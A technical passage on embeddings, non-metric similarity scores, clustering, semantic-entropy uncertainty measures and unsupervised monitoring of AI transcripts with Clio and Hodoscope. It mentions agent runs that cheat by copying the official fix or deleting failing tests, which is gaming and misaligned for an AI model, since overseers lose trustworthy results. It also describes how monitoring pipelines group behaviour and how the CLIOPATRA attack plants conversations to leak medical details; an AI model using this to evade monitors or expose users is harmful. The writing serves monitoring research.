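as the query's vector. The inner product is then the value of the polynomial at t. It is 0.5 for items 3 and 7, and −0.5 or lower for every other whole number. Five dimensions are therefore enough for every possible pair, however many items there are. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, give the general result, which goes back to 1985: 2k + 1 dimensions are enough if each query has k relevant items.

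The drawback is a small margin, which is the gap between the scores and the threshold when all vectors have length 1. With 100 items, item 100 scores about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ on the query for items 99 and 100, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. A better arrangement in five dimensions guarantees a margin of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, but that is still far too small in practice. Bangachev and colleagues point out that a small margin makes retrieval brittle, because a slight change to a text can move its score across the threshold.

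They then asked how many dimensions a good margin requires. If every set of k items out of n must be retrievable, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k) for large k, however many dimensions are available. A number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. For a given k, the number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of items. In the earlier example of retrieving any 1,000 transcripts out of a hundred thousand, the figure of 2,334 dimensions was based on a margin of 0.1, but the largest possible margin for sets of that size is about 0.016. At that margin, Weller and colleagues' formula gives a lower bound of about 1,340 dimensions.

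The two groups also disagree about an experiment in which Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly, adding items until training could no longer get every pair right. They fitted a curve to the item counts at which training failed and extrapolated it to about 4 million items for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They called this a best case because real encoders also have to compute the vectors from text. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same InfoNCE loss and got similar results. But when they switched to a sigmoid loss, which makes a separate yes-or-no judgment for each query and item, training succeeded close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of items. So the curve mostly reflects the choice of loss rather than a geometric limit.

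Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from short descriptions of what people like, with queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two correct answers among 50,000 texts. The best encoders found barely 20% of the correct answers, even when they could return 100 texts per query. No encoder solved a version with only 46 texts, although 12 dimensions were enough when the vectors were adjusted directly rather than produced by an encoder. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given all 46 texts and the queries together.

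More recent evidence points to training as the main problem. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed in 20 search datasets and used the correct answers to look for the best possible vector for each query. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, even with document vectors from a small, old encoder. Trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. On a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, the larger of two encoders reached 98% on its training queries but 25% on new ones.

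Choosing a query's vector with the answers already known shows only that a good vector exists, and finding it from the query's text may be very hard. Wikum and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which a small network could encode every query perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need an exponential number of steps to beat guessing. The one clear exception to their main finding was a dataset in which a typical query had 529 relevant documents, which fits the importance of k in the theory. A developer whose encoder misses relevant transcripts should probably look at its training data and loss before making its vectors longer.

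Another option is to keep several vectors per text. Multi-vector models usually compare each of the query's vectors with its best match in the document and add up the results. One such model reached 99.8% on new LIMIT queries after training, while the larger single-vector encoder reached 7%. Multi-vector models need more storage and computation per item. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) reports that compressing the vectors into one may require far more dimensions than the original set had in total.

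### Transforming the scores

None of this helps with scores that violate the triangle inequality, because the bound of 1/λ applies to any encoder whose distances are a metric. One workaround is to transform the scores before placing the items. For example, raising the dissimilarities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 to the power 0.3 gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0.97, which satisfy the inequality. The order stays the same, so a search for the nearest transcripts gives the same results.

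The transform works because it is concave: it flattens out as its input grows, so it shrinks large numbers proportionally more than small ones. But it also reduces the contrast between the long side and the short ones from 9:1 to about 1.9:1. Any function that turns these scores into valid distances must reduce the contrast to 2:1 or less, because the long side of a triangle can't be longer than the two short sides combined, and here the short sides are equal. Adding 0.7 to every dissimilarity, for example, gives 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, which is exactly 2:1.

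The worst triple determines the transform for the whole table. If another triple had dissimilarities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9, the power would have to fall to about 0.15, and a contrast of 9 to 1 anywhere in the table would shrink to 1.4 to 1. As the power approaches zero, all dissimilarities approach 1, leaving a valid metric that contains no information. A developer may therefore do better to remove or rescore a few bad triples than to compress all the other contrasts.

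If a table of distances already obeys the triangle inequality, a milder transform, the square root, can be enough. It turns the star's distances of 1 and 2 into 1 and √2, which fit exactly if the hub is at the origin and the three leaves lie at distance 1 along perpendicular axes. *Hilbert Exclusion* cites a general result that any four items in a metric space fit exactly in three-dimensional Euclidean space after taking the square root of their distances, but this is not guaranteed for larger sets.

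### Networks that obey the triangle inequality

A developer can also keep the triangle inequality but give up straight-line distance. For example, the hub of the star can be at (0, 0) and its leaves at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with the distance between two points defined as the larger of their differences in the two coordinates. Every leaf is then 1 from the hub and 2 from the other leaves, as required, in only two dimensions.

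Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *An Inductive Bias for Distances*, designed neural networks that learn such distances. An encoder first gives each item a vector. The network then takes the difference between two vectors and computes a number f from it that is guaranteed to obey the triangle inequality. One design, the Wide Norm, computes several Mahalanobis lengths of the difference and combines their maximum and their average. Another, the Deep Norm, restricts the weights of an ordinary network so that f is convex and doubles whenever its input doubles. These two properties are enough, because

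f(x + y) = 2f((x + y)/2) ≤ f(x) + f(y)

Here the inequality is the definition of convexity at the midpoint.

Both designs matched the distances of another four-item metric in two dimensions, while straight-line distance could not match them in any number of dimensions. Pitis and colleagues also used the networks to repair 200-item distance tables that violated the triangle inequality. For symmetric tables, the relative error was 2.0% with Deep Norms and 9.1% with straight-line distance. For asymmetric tables, the errors were 7.3% and 20.2%, partly because a Deep Norm can give (x, y) and (y, x) different values. That would suit a developer searching for runs that contain a known exploit, where the direction of the comparison matters.

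However, the distances from these networks still can't match 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 with a distortion below 4.5.

### Embeddings that allow violations

The last option is to keep vectors but compare them with a function that can break the triangle inequality. The simplest such function subtracts some of the squared differences instead of adding them all. Suppose A is at (−0.45, 0), C is at (0.45, 0) and B is at (0, √0.1925), or about (0, 0.439). Define the squared dissimilarity as the squared difference in the first coordinate minus the squared difference in the second. It is 0.81 for A and C, and 0.2025 − 0.1925 = 0.01 for both A and B and B and C. The dissimilarities are therefore exactly 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which break the triangle inequality because 0.9 is greater than 0.1 + 0.1.

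If classical scaling keeps the negative eigenvalues and subtracts the squared differences in their coordinates, it produces what mathematicians call a pseudo-Euclidean space. For the star, the third coordinate differs by 1/√3 between the hub and each leaf, so the squared distance from the hub to a leaf becomes 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the correct value. According to *Metric and non-metric proximity transformations at linear costs* (2014), the method can represent any symmetric table with zeros on its diagonal. When the number of dimensions is limited, Deng and colleagues choose the eigenvalues that reduce the error most. For the earlier eigenvalues of 5, 1, −1 and −1, the best two are 5 and −1, which reduce the error term from 6 to 2.

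Placing N items in a vector space with exact distances can take as many as N − 1 dimensions, and allowing some error doesn't always help. Muravya and colleagues studied metrics whose distances all lie between 1 and 5. In the worst case, the number of dimensions stays proportional to N for any distortion below 3. For a hundred thousand transcripts, their bound is more than 3,100 dimensions. The number falls to about log N only when the distortion exceeds 5, but a distortion that large would also allow every distance to be replaced with the same number.

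Random compression also works less well here, because the squared dissimilarity can be a small difference between two large sums, so small errors in either sum can change it a lot. Muravya and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for these spaces to derive a bound on the number of dimensions needed. The bound grows with C², where C is the ratio of the sum of all the squared differences, with none subtracted, to the squared dissimilarity. For A and B, C is (0.2025 + 0.1925)/0.01 = 39.5, which multiplies the bound by about 1,560.

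Similar methods exist for vehicle routes, where the standard dissimilarities also violate the triangle inequality. Dynamic time warping, for instance, matches the points of two routes, allows one point to match several, and adds up the distances between matched points. In *Towards Robust Trajectory Embedding for Similarity Computation*, Si, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give an example of three short routes with dissimilarities of 4, 9 and 15, where the largest exceeds the sum of the other two. When they tested existing encoders, which used straight-line distance, accuracy fell significantly as the violations became more severe.

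Their remedy is an add-on for existing encoders. It adds a coordinate a₀ to each vector, which places the vector on a curved surface, and computes

d(a, b) = |−a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ| − β

where β sets the shape of the surface. This Lorentz distance is zero only between identical points, but it can break the triangle inequality. With β = 0.04, it can reproduce 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 exactly. A small network then decides how much weight to give the Lorentz distance and how much to give straight-line distance for each pair, since many pairs cause no violations. Si and colleagues report that the add-on improved several leading route encoders on real data. Agent transcripts are also sequences, so the idea may carry over, but the routes had a known formula to imitate, whereas a developer would need enough scores from a pair scorer to train on.

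All these embeddings reproduce the scores but lose the properties that make distances convenient. A search can no longer safely use the triangle inequality to skip transcripts. In a pseudo-Euclidean space, two different transcripts can have a zero or negative squared dissimilarity, so the "nearest" centre in k-means is no longer clearly defined.

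## Clustering outputs without assuming a distance

Several clustering methods never average the items themselves, so they can use a pair scorer's output directly. k-medoids works like k-means, except that the centre of each group, the medoid, is one of its members. It assigns every item to the least dissimilar medoid, then chooses as each group's new medoid the member with the lowest total dissimilarity to the others. Average linkage starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the lowest average dissimilarity between their members. Both methods need only a table of dissimilarities, which doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality. *On the Consistency of Metric and Non-Metric K-medoids* (2020) studies k-medoids both with and without the triangle inequality.

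Spectral clustering needs a graph in which each pair of items has a similarity weight w. The weights must be symmetric and non-negative, so a developer has to average the two orders of an asymmetric scorer and deal with any negative cosines, for instance by setting them to zero. The method looks for numbers f(x), one per item, that keep

Σ w(x, y) (f(x) − f(y))²

small without being the same for every item. Strongly linked items then get similar numbers. The solutions are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a table with each item's total weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each pair elsewhere. To find k groups, the method takes the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, uses their entries as coordinates and runs k-means on those.

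All of these methods will run on the three transcripts, where B has a similarity of 0.9 to both A and C but A and C have a similarity of only 0.1. None can produce groups that fit all three scores. Being in the same group is transitive, so any grouping must either separate B from a transcript it closely resembles or put A and C together. With two groups, k-medoids can place B with A or with C equally well, and average linkage has the same tie. Spectral clustering places B exactly halfway between A and C.

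### Semantic entropy

This problem affects a popular way of detecting when a model is unsure. If a model gives a different answer each time it gets the same question, its answers are probably unreliable. Differences in wording shouldn't count, though, since a model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has no doubt about the capital of France. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore measured how much the meaning varies. Their semantic entropy takes three steps:

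- Sample several answers to the question. Their main experiments used ten.
- Merge the answers that mean the same. A small language model checks whether each of two answers entails the other (that is, whether the other follows from it), given the question. The answers match if both checks succeed.
- Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy −Σ p ln p over the groups.

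Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three answers is 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

Kuhn and colleagues used the score to predict which of a 30-billion-parameter model's answers were wrong. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.80 for an entropy that adjusted for answer length but ignored meaning. Neither score can detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

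### When "same meaning" is not transitive

The published algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. The new answer joins a group if it matches that member, and starts its own group if it matches none. This saves comparisons and is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive.

Suppose a model gives three answers about the height of a tower: about 300 metres (A), about 310 metres (B) and about 320 metres (C). An entailment model that tolerates small differences might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A's group. C is compared only with A, doesn't match, and starts a new group. Taking each group's share of the answers as its probability, the entropy is

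−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.64

If B arrives first, both of the others match it, so there is one group and the entropy is 0. The same three answers therefore count as uncertain or as completely certain, depending on their order. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with B give 0 and the other four give 0.64. (When B arrives last, it matches both existing groups. The printed pseudocode has no instruction to stop at the first match, but its comments imply one.)

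Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their matching is not strictly transitive and that the groups might depend on the order of comparison, but they report no noticeable problem in practice because the matches usually looked clear-cut. This is plausible for trivia questions, whose answers are mostly a word or two. Still, their entailment model agreed with human labels on 92.7% of trivia examples, and at that rate about three of the 45 pairs among ten answers would be wrong. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical and agreement fell to 61%. Longer answers that overlap only in part should also be harder to match.

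One fix is to compare every pair of answers and group them using all the results at once, so that their order doesn't matter. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, asks a language model whether the two answers in each pair mean the same thing, links those that do, and applies spectral clustering. Liu assumes that the answers have true groups, and that the model links two answers with probability p if they belong to the same group and with a lower probability q if they don't. Under these assumptions, for a fixed number of groups of similar size, the error in the entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of answers n grows.

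The developer has to supply the number of groups or estimate it, for example by testing how well each candidate number predicts held-out links. The assumption that errors are random is optimistic here. An entailment model that always treats heights 10 metres apart as matching makes systematic errors, which more answers won't average out.

### Kernel language entropy

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) skips the grouping and computes an entropy directly from the graded similarities. An entailment model classifies each pair of answers in both directions. Each entailment adds 1 to the pair's weight, each neutral result adds 0.5 and each contradiction adds 0.

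These weights define a graph with Laplacian L, and the method then computes the heat kernel

K = e^(−tL)

If one unit of heat starts on answer x and flows along the links for a time t, K(x, y) is the amount that ends up at y, so it is large when many strong links join the two answers. The method rescales K so that every answer has the same similarity to itself and the eigenvalues λ add up to 1. The final score is the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, which treats the eigenvalues as if they were the probabilities of groups.

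The table compares the two scores for three answers, using the default t = 0.3 and assuming that non-matching answers contradict each other.

| | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All three match | 0 | 0.73 |
| A matches B and B matches C only | 0 or 0.64 | 0.90 |
| None match | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Kernel language entropy gives the chain a single value between the two extremes, whatever the order. However, three equivalent answers score 0.73 instead of 0, because the heat doesn't spread evenly in so short a time. So the scores are useful for ranking questions by uncertainty but have no simple meaning on their own.

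Nikitin and colleagues also proved that for any grouping, some kernel has a von Neumann entropy equal to the semantic entropy. If a group has m answers and total probability p, this kernel assigns p/m to every pair within the group, including each answer paired with itself, and 0 to pairs from different groups. An m × m block whose entries are all p/m has one eigenvalue equal to p and the rest 0, so the nonzero eigenvalues of the whole table are the group probabilities. For the groups {A, B} and {C}, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives an entropy of 0.64 again.

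Kernel language entropy includes semantic entropy as a special case, but this doesn't show that the heat kernel predicts errors better. The evidence for that comes from tests on 12 models and five question sets, in which the heat kernel's advantage was clear for models trained to follow instructions and marginal for the others. For Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the two largest models, the heat kernel's AUROC averaged 0.79 over the five sets, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for asking the model whether its answer was true. For Falcon 40B Instruct, semantic entropy did slightly better on one set (0.78 against 0.76).

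### Similarities that miss the fact in question

Both entropies depend on the pairwise comparisons they receive. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that these comparisons are the main weakness of such methods, and that researchers have spent too much effort on the formulas that summarise them. They tested the usual comparisons on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers:

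| Comparison | Pairs tested | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | Same answer with the key fact changed | 0.91 |
| Model's internal activations | Contradictory answers with the same ending | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | Correct answers of very different lengths | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | Correct sentence and the bare reference answer | 0.27 |

The first two averages should be low and the last two should be high. The encoder's 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some encoders give nearly every pair a high cosine. The encoder can still distinguish matching answers if they score even higher. The low scores from entailment models are a more direct problem for semantic entropy, which puts two answers in separate groups if entailment fails in either direction. It could then treat "It is Paris" and a longer sentence with the same meaning as disagreeing.

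Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had a larger model mark each as right or wrong. Two right answers to a question made a positive pair, and a right and a wrong answer made a negative pair. They trained the encoder on triplets of these answers with a margin of 0.2. The encoder reads the question with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters.

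They then put the new similarities into seven existing methods and tested each on 18 model-dataset combinations not used in training. Results improved in 120 of 126 cases. The table shows the average AUROC for three of the methods.

| | Original comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the cosine table's eigenvalues | 0.679 | 0.759 |

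Better comparisons raised semantic entropy's score by 0.116, whereas switching to kernel language entropy with the old comparisons raised the score by only 0.067. This supports the argument, although the formula still makes some difference with the new encoder. The encoder is also faster, comparing 20 answers in 0.03 to 0.04 seconds instead of more than a second.

The training method assumes that all right answers to a question state the same fact. This assumption fails for a request such as "name a river in France", and it would fail for many agent tasks, where two successful runs can do quite different things. A better encoder also does not make matching transitive. Hoche and colleagues group answers by counting two as the same if their cosine exceeds 0.5. Only the neighbouring pairs would match among the earlier vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, so grouping them greedily would still give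 results that depend on their order.

### Constant shift embedding

A developer may still prefer k-means, which is fast and gives each group a centre that new items can be compared with. Kernel k-means can work from a table of kernel values without computing any vectors. But suitable vectors must still exist, and *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) gives an example of six points for which they don't.

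Constant shift embedding changes a table of dissimilarities so that the items can be placed exactly in Euclidean space. *Going Metric*, by Roth, Laub and colleagues, describes the method, as does *Optimal cluster preserving embedding of nonmetric proximity data* (2003). The method first averages the two values for each pair, one for each order, then double-centres the table of squared dissimilarities as classical scaling does. If the lowest eigenvalue λ of the result is negative, it adds −2λ to every squared dissimilarity between different items. This is the smallest constant that makes an exact Euclidean placement possible.

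The star from the discussion of distortion has a lowest eigenvalue of −0.25, so the constant is 0.5. Adding it to the squared distances of 1 and 4 gives 1.5 and 4.5. An equilateral triangle with sides of √4.5 has its centre exactly √1.5 from each corner, so the hub now fits at the centre.

The shift leaves the best clustering unchanged if the cost of a group is the sum of the squared dissimilarities over its pairs, divided by its number of members. For points in Euclidean space, this is exactly the cost that k-means tries to minimise. A group of m items has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so adding a constant c to each pair raises the group's cost by c(m − 1)/2. Over k groups with n items in total, the increase is

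c(n − k)/2

which is the same for every way of forming k groups. For the star with two groups, the increase is 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5. Leaving one leaf by itself costs 2 before the shift and 2.5 after it. Pairing the hub with one leaf costs 2.5 and then 3, and leaving the hub by itself costs 4 and then 4.5. *Validity of Clusters Produced By kernel-k-means With Kernel-Trick* (2017) concludes from the same invariance that developers can run kernel k-means without checking whether vectors exist.

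The shift changes the ratios between distances. For the transcripts with dissimilarities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the required constant is about 0.257, and the new distances are 0.52, 0.52 and 1.03. As with the earlier transforms, a few badly inconsistent scores can shrink the relative differences across the whole table.

The shift also doesn't preserve comparisons between different numbers of groups. It raises the k-means objective by c(n − k)/2, which is smaller when k is larger, so a developer who chooses k by comparing objective values will be biased towards more groups. Only the best clustering is sure to stay the same, and k-means often stops at a worse one. A large shift also makes all the items nearly equidistant, which can make good groups harder to find.

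Roth and colleagues warn that the guarantee also fails if the next method's best answer changes when a constant is added. They still report good results from going beyond the guarantee in a test on 84 protein sequences from five genera of bacteria, compared using alignment scores that don't behave like distances. k-means put 17 sequences in the wrong genus, but only 3 when they kept just five dimensions of the shifted embedding to remove noise. Dropping dimensions can change the best clustering, which was the aim here, but they chose five after trying several numbers.

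### Learning from similarities to landmarks

If a developer has labels for some runs, a similarity measure can be useful without becoming a distance. *A Theory of Learning with Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Srebro, 2008) gives an example much like the three transcripts, in which documents count as similar if they share an author or a keyword. No kernel can give three documents pairwise similarities of 1, 1 and 0 if each document's similarity to itself is 1. Raising the self-similarities to 1.41 fixes this, but a similarity of 1 is then only 0.71 times a document's similarity to itself.

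In their theory, a measure is instead good if it helps to tell two classes apart. In the simplest version, nearly every item must be more similar, on average, to random items of its own class than to random items of the other class, by at least some gap γ. The scores must lie between −1 and 1, but they don't have to be symmetric or obey any other axiom. A developer can then assign a new run to the class whose labelled examples it is more similar to on average. With a gap of 0.5, about 236 examples of each class are enough to be 95% sure of an error rate within 5 percentage points of the share of items that lack the gap.

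The gap has to hold for nearly every item, not just on average across pairs. Suppose a measure uses a single feature that is misleading for a quarter of the runs in each class. Pairs from the same class can still be more similar than pairs from different classes by 0.5 on average, but no classifier based on this measure can exceed 75% accuracy.

Some useful measures fail this simple test because a class contains very different items. In an example adapted from Balcan and colleagues, half of all cheating runs copy the official fix and half delete the failing tests. The table shows each run's average similarity to three sets of examples.

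| New run | All cheats | Copiers only | Honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deleter | 0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Honest run | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

A copier is more similar to the honest runs (0.5) than to the cheats as a whole (0.25). If the developer uses only copiers to represent the cheats, every run, including the deleters, is closer to its own class by 0.5. The broader definition therefore requires only that some set of "reasonable" examples exists for which nearly every item has such a gap, and nobody has to know in advance which examples belong to it.

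A learning algorithm can find suitable examples by using landmarks. The developer picks d runs at random as landmarks, without labelling them, and represents every run by the list of its similarities to them. An ordinary linear classifier, trained on labelled runs, then learns how much weight to give each landmark. In the example, it could give the deleters no weight. Balcan, Blum and Srebro, in *Improved Guarantees for Learning via Similarity Functions*, proved that a good linear classifier very probably exists if

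d = (2/τ) [ln(2/δ) + 8 ln(2/δ)/γ²]

Here τ is the share of all runs that are reasonable examples, and δ is both the chance of failure and the extra error allowed. When the reasonable set is half cheats and half honest runs, γ is half the gap, or 0.25 in the example. With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the formula gives about 1,900 landmarks. If only 1% of runs are reasonable examples, it gives about 95,000. Needing so many landmarks is a serious limitation when cheating is rare, although a developer who already knows of some cheats can include them deliberately. The number of labelled runs needed grows much more slowly as τ shrinks, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/τ.

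Balcan and colleagues also proved that any kernel that separates two classes well is a good similarity measure in this sense, though learning with it may then take more examples. But some learning problems have a good similarity measure and no good kernel.

Landmarks also reduce the computing time pair scorers need. Comparing a hundred thousand transcripts with 1,900 landmarks takes 190 million passes, or about 22 days at the speed assumed earlier, whereas comparing all pairs of transcripts would take a year and a half.

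The lists of similarities are ordinary vectors, so k-means can use them even if the original scores break the triangle inequality. But the guarantee covers classification with labels, not clustering. Distances between the lists can also differ a lot from the scores. If A, B and C are the landmarks, A becomes (1, 0.9, 0.1) and B becomes (0.9, 1, 0.9). These vectors are 0.81 apart, although the scorer rated the two transcripts nearly identical, mainly because A's similarity to C is 0.1 and B's is 0.9.

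## Grouping transcripts to find misbehaviour nobody specified

Landmarks help a developer who has labelled examples of cheating. Without labels, or any idea of what misbehaviour to expect, the developer needs unsupervised monitoring, in which a program groups the transcripts and a person judges them. Anthropic's Clio, from December 2024, is an early system of this kind.

### How Clio groups conversations

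Clio works in five steps:

- Extract a facet, which is one attribute of a conversation, such as its language or the task the user wants done. For the task, a small model reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out private details.
- Turn each description into a vector with a sentence encoder.
- Group the vectors with k-means, often into thousands of clusters.
- Have a larger model read a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and write a title and a short summary.
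- Arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad headings and open the ones that look suspicious.

The facet determines which differences the grouping ignores. Two requests for help with Python are placed close together when the facet is the topic, however the users phrase them, but may be far apart when it is the user's prompting style. Tamkin and colleagues tried several clustering methods and kept k-means because conversations vary continuously rather than forming well-separated groups.

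Processing 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation. The first step, the only one in which a model reads every conversation, accounts for $45.00 of that. At the same prices, our developer's 100,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $270, which is still very cheap.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's steps separately and together. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. For the combined test, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped them without knowing the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set with 18 harmful topics, the figure was 84%,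 partly because some topics overlapped.

The test shows that the clusters rarely mixed topics, but not that Clio would have found the same topics itself, because the last step used a supplied list of the correct topics. When Clio created the broad headings too, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under headings about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

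### What Clio found

For safety work, Anthropic switches off two of Clio's privacy protections (the minimum cluster size and the final check of the summaries), and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts. Besides the accounts generating search-engine keywords, Tamkin and colleagues found a large group using the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

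Clusters can also reveal patterns in a judge's errors that would be much harder to see by reading misjudged conversations one at a time. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The clusters where the two measures disagreed included requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, which the classifiers had wrongly flagged, and translations of sexually explicit text, which they had often missed.

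Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups were studying ordinary use, but some of their clusters showed people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic passes such clusters to its safeguards team. According to an online index to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used Clio when assessing that model's welfare, to find the kinds of conversation in which its models express positive or negative feelings.

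Anthropic's appendix to the pilot report (2026) warns that if the facet is what went wrong in each conversation, the model will describe a problem even when there was none, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. The appendix also warns that cluster titles tend to be exaggerated, partly because Clio's prompt favours clusters that clearly describe harm. For instance, agreeing with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster's size is a poor estimate of how common a behaviour is. Anthropic recommends counting with a classifier and using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

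The appendix also says that the published accuracy figures cover only facets about topics. They therefore don't show how accurately Clio groups conversations by the model's behaviour, which is the grouping a developer needs to find misbehaviour.

### Private details in cluster summaries

Grouping is supposed to protect users' privacy, because analysts see descriptions of clusters rather than the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues' automated auditor found private information in about 10% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, 1.5% of their individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries.

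How well this works depends on how the summaries are written. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations, grouped the conversations with k-means, and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them. Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. No planted strings remained, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

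The first result is unsurprising, since a summary that quotes users will often quote their email addresses. The second is weaker than it looks, because the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings. The test also counts only exact copies, so a summary could identify someone as "the only dentist in" a named village and still pass.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more determined attacker, who plants conversations designed to make the summaries reveal a particular person's medical history. They ran a local copy of Clio on public chats and added invented patients as targets. With 1,000 chats and an attacker who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, the attack identified the disease with near certainty for 65% of patients when Qwen models ran the pipeline and 17% when Claude models did. The share was lower in larger collections, falling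 from 26% with 1,000 chats to 2% with 100,000 when Claude models ran the pipeline and the attacker knew five symptoms.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study was sampling or what it was asking. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might have this information. Anthropic also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, and the auditors failed to identify any user in two weeks. The two results are compatible, because the auditors worked from clusters that Anthropic was about to publish, while Annamalai and colleagues planted conversations beforehand. A company that lets outsiders choose the questions should take the second risk more seriously than one that keeps the system to itself.

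### Hodoscope

Clio shows an analyst everything that is common, most of which is harmless. Hodoscope, which Zhong and colleagues released in 2026, narrows the search by comparing groups of agent runs, such as runs by different models on the same test, and looking for actions that are common in one group and rare in the rest. They reasoned that misbehaviour is usually uneven across groups, because one model may have learned a trick that others haven't, or one test may have a loophole that others lack.

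It first splits each run into actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result. A language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in the Django codebase becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The prompt instructs the model to omit file names and other details of the codebase, and to describe failed actions as failures.

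An encoder turns each summary into a vector, and a method called t-SNE places the vectors as points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay together. A large group could dominate this plot, so Hodoscope temporarily duplicates points from smaller groups until all the groups are the same size.

Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the plane. It puts a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps within a group. If f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, and there are K groups, the density difference is

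Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ f_h(p)

where the sum covers every group h other than g. Suppose three models have densities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point. The difference for the first model is 0.09 − 0.04/2 = 0.07, so it performs this kind of action unusually often. The reviewer sees such regions in red and can click on any point to read the original action.

Hodoscope can also produce a reading list. It starts with the action that has the highest density difference, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

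score = weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

The weight runs from 0.1 to 1 where the group is over-represented and from 0 to 0.1 where it is under-represented. Suppose the list already has one search of the git history. A second such search, with weight 1 and distance 0.2, scores 0.2. A different kind of action, with weight 0.5 and distance 2, scores 1, so it goes on the list before the second search. The reviewer therefore sees different kinds of suspicious action early on.

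### Why a distorted picture can still work

A two-dimensional picture can't preserve the distances among thousands of embeddings, so it distorts them badly. This need not spoil the density difference, which depends on which actions are near a point and which groups they come from. If searches of the git history form a tight cluster, it doesn't matter whether t-SNE places that cluster beside the test runs or far from them.

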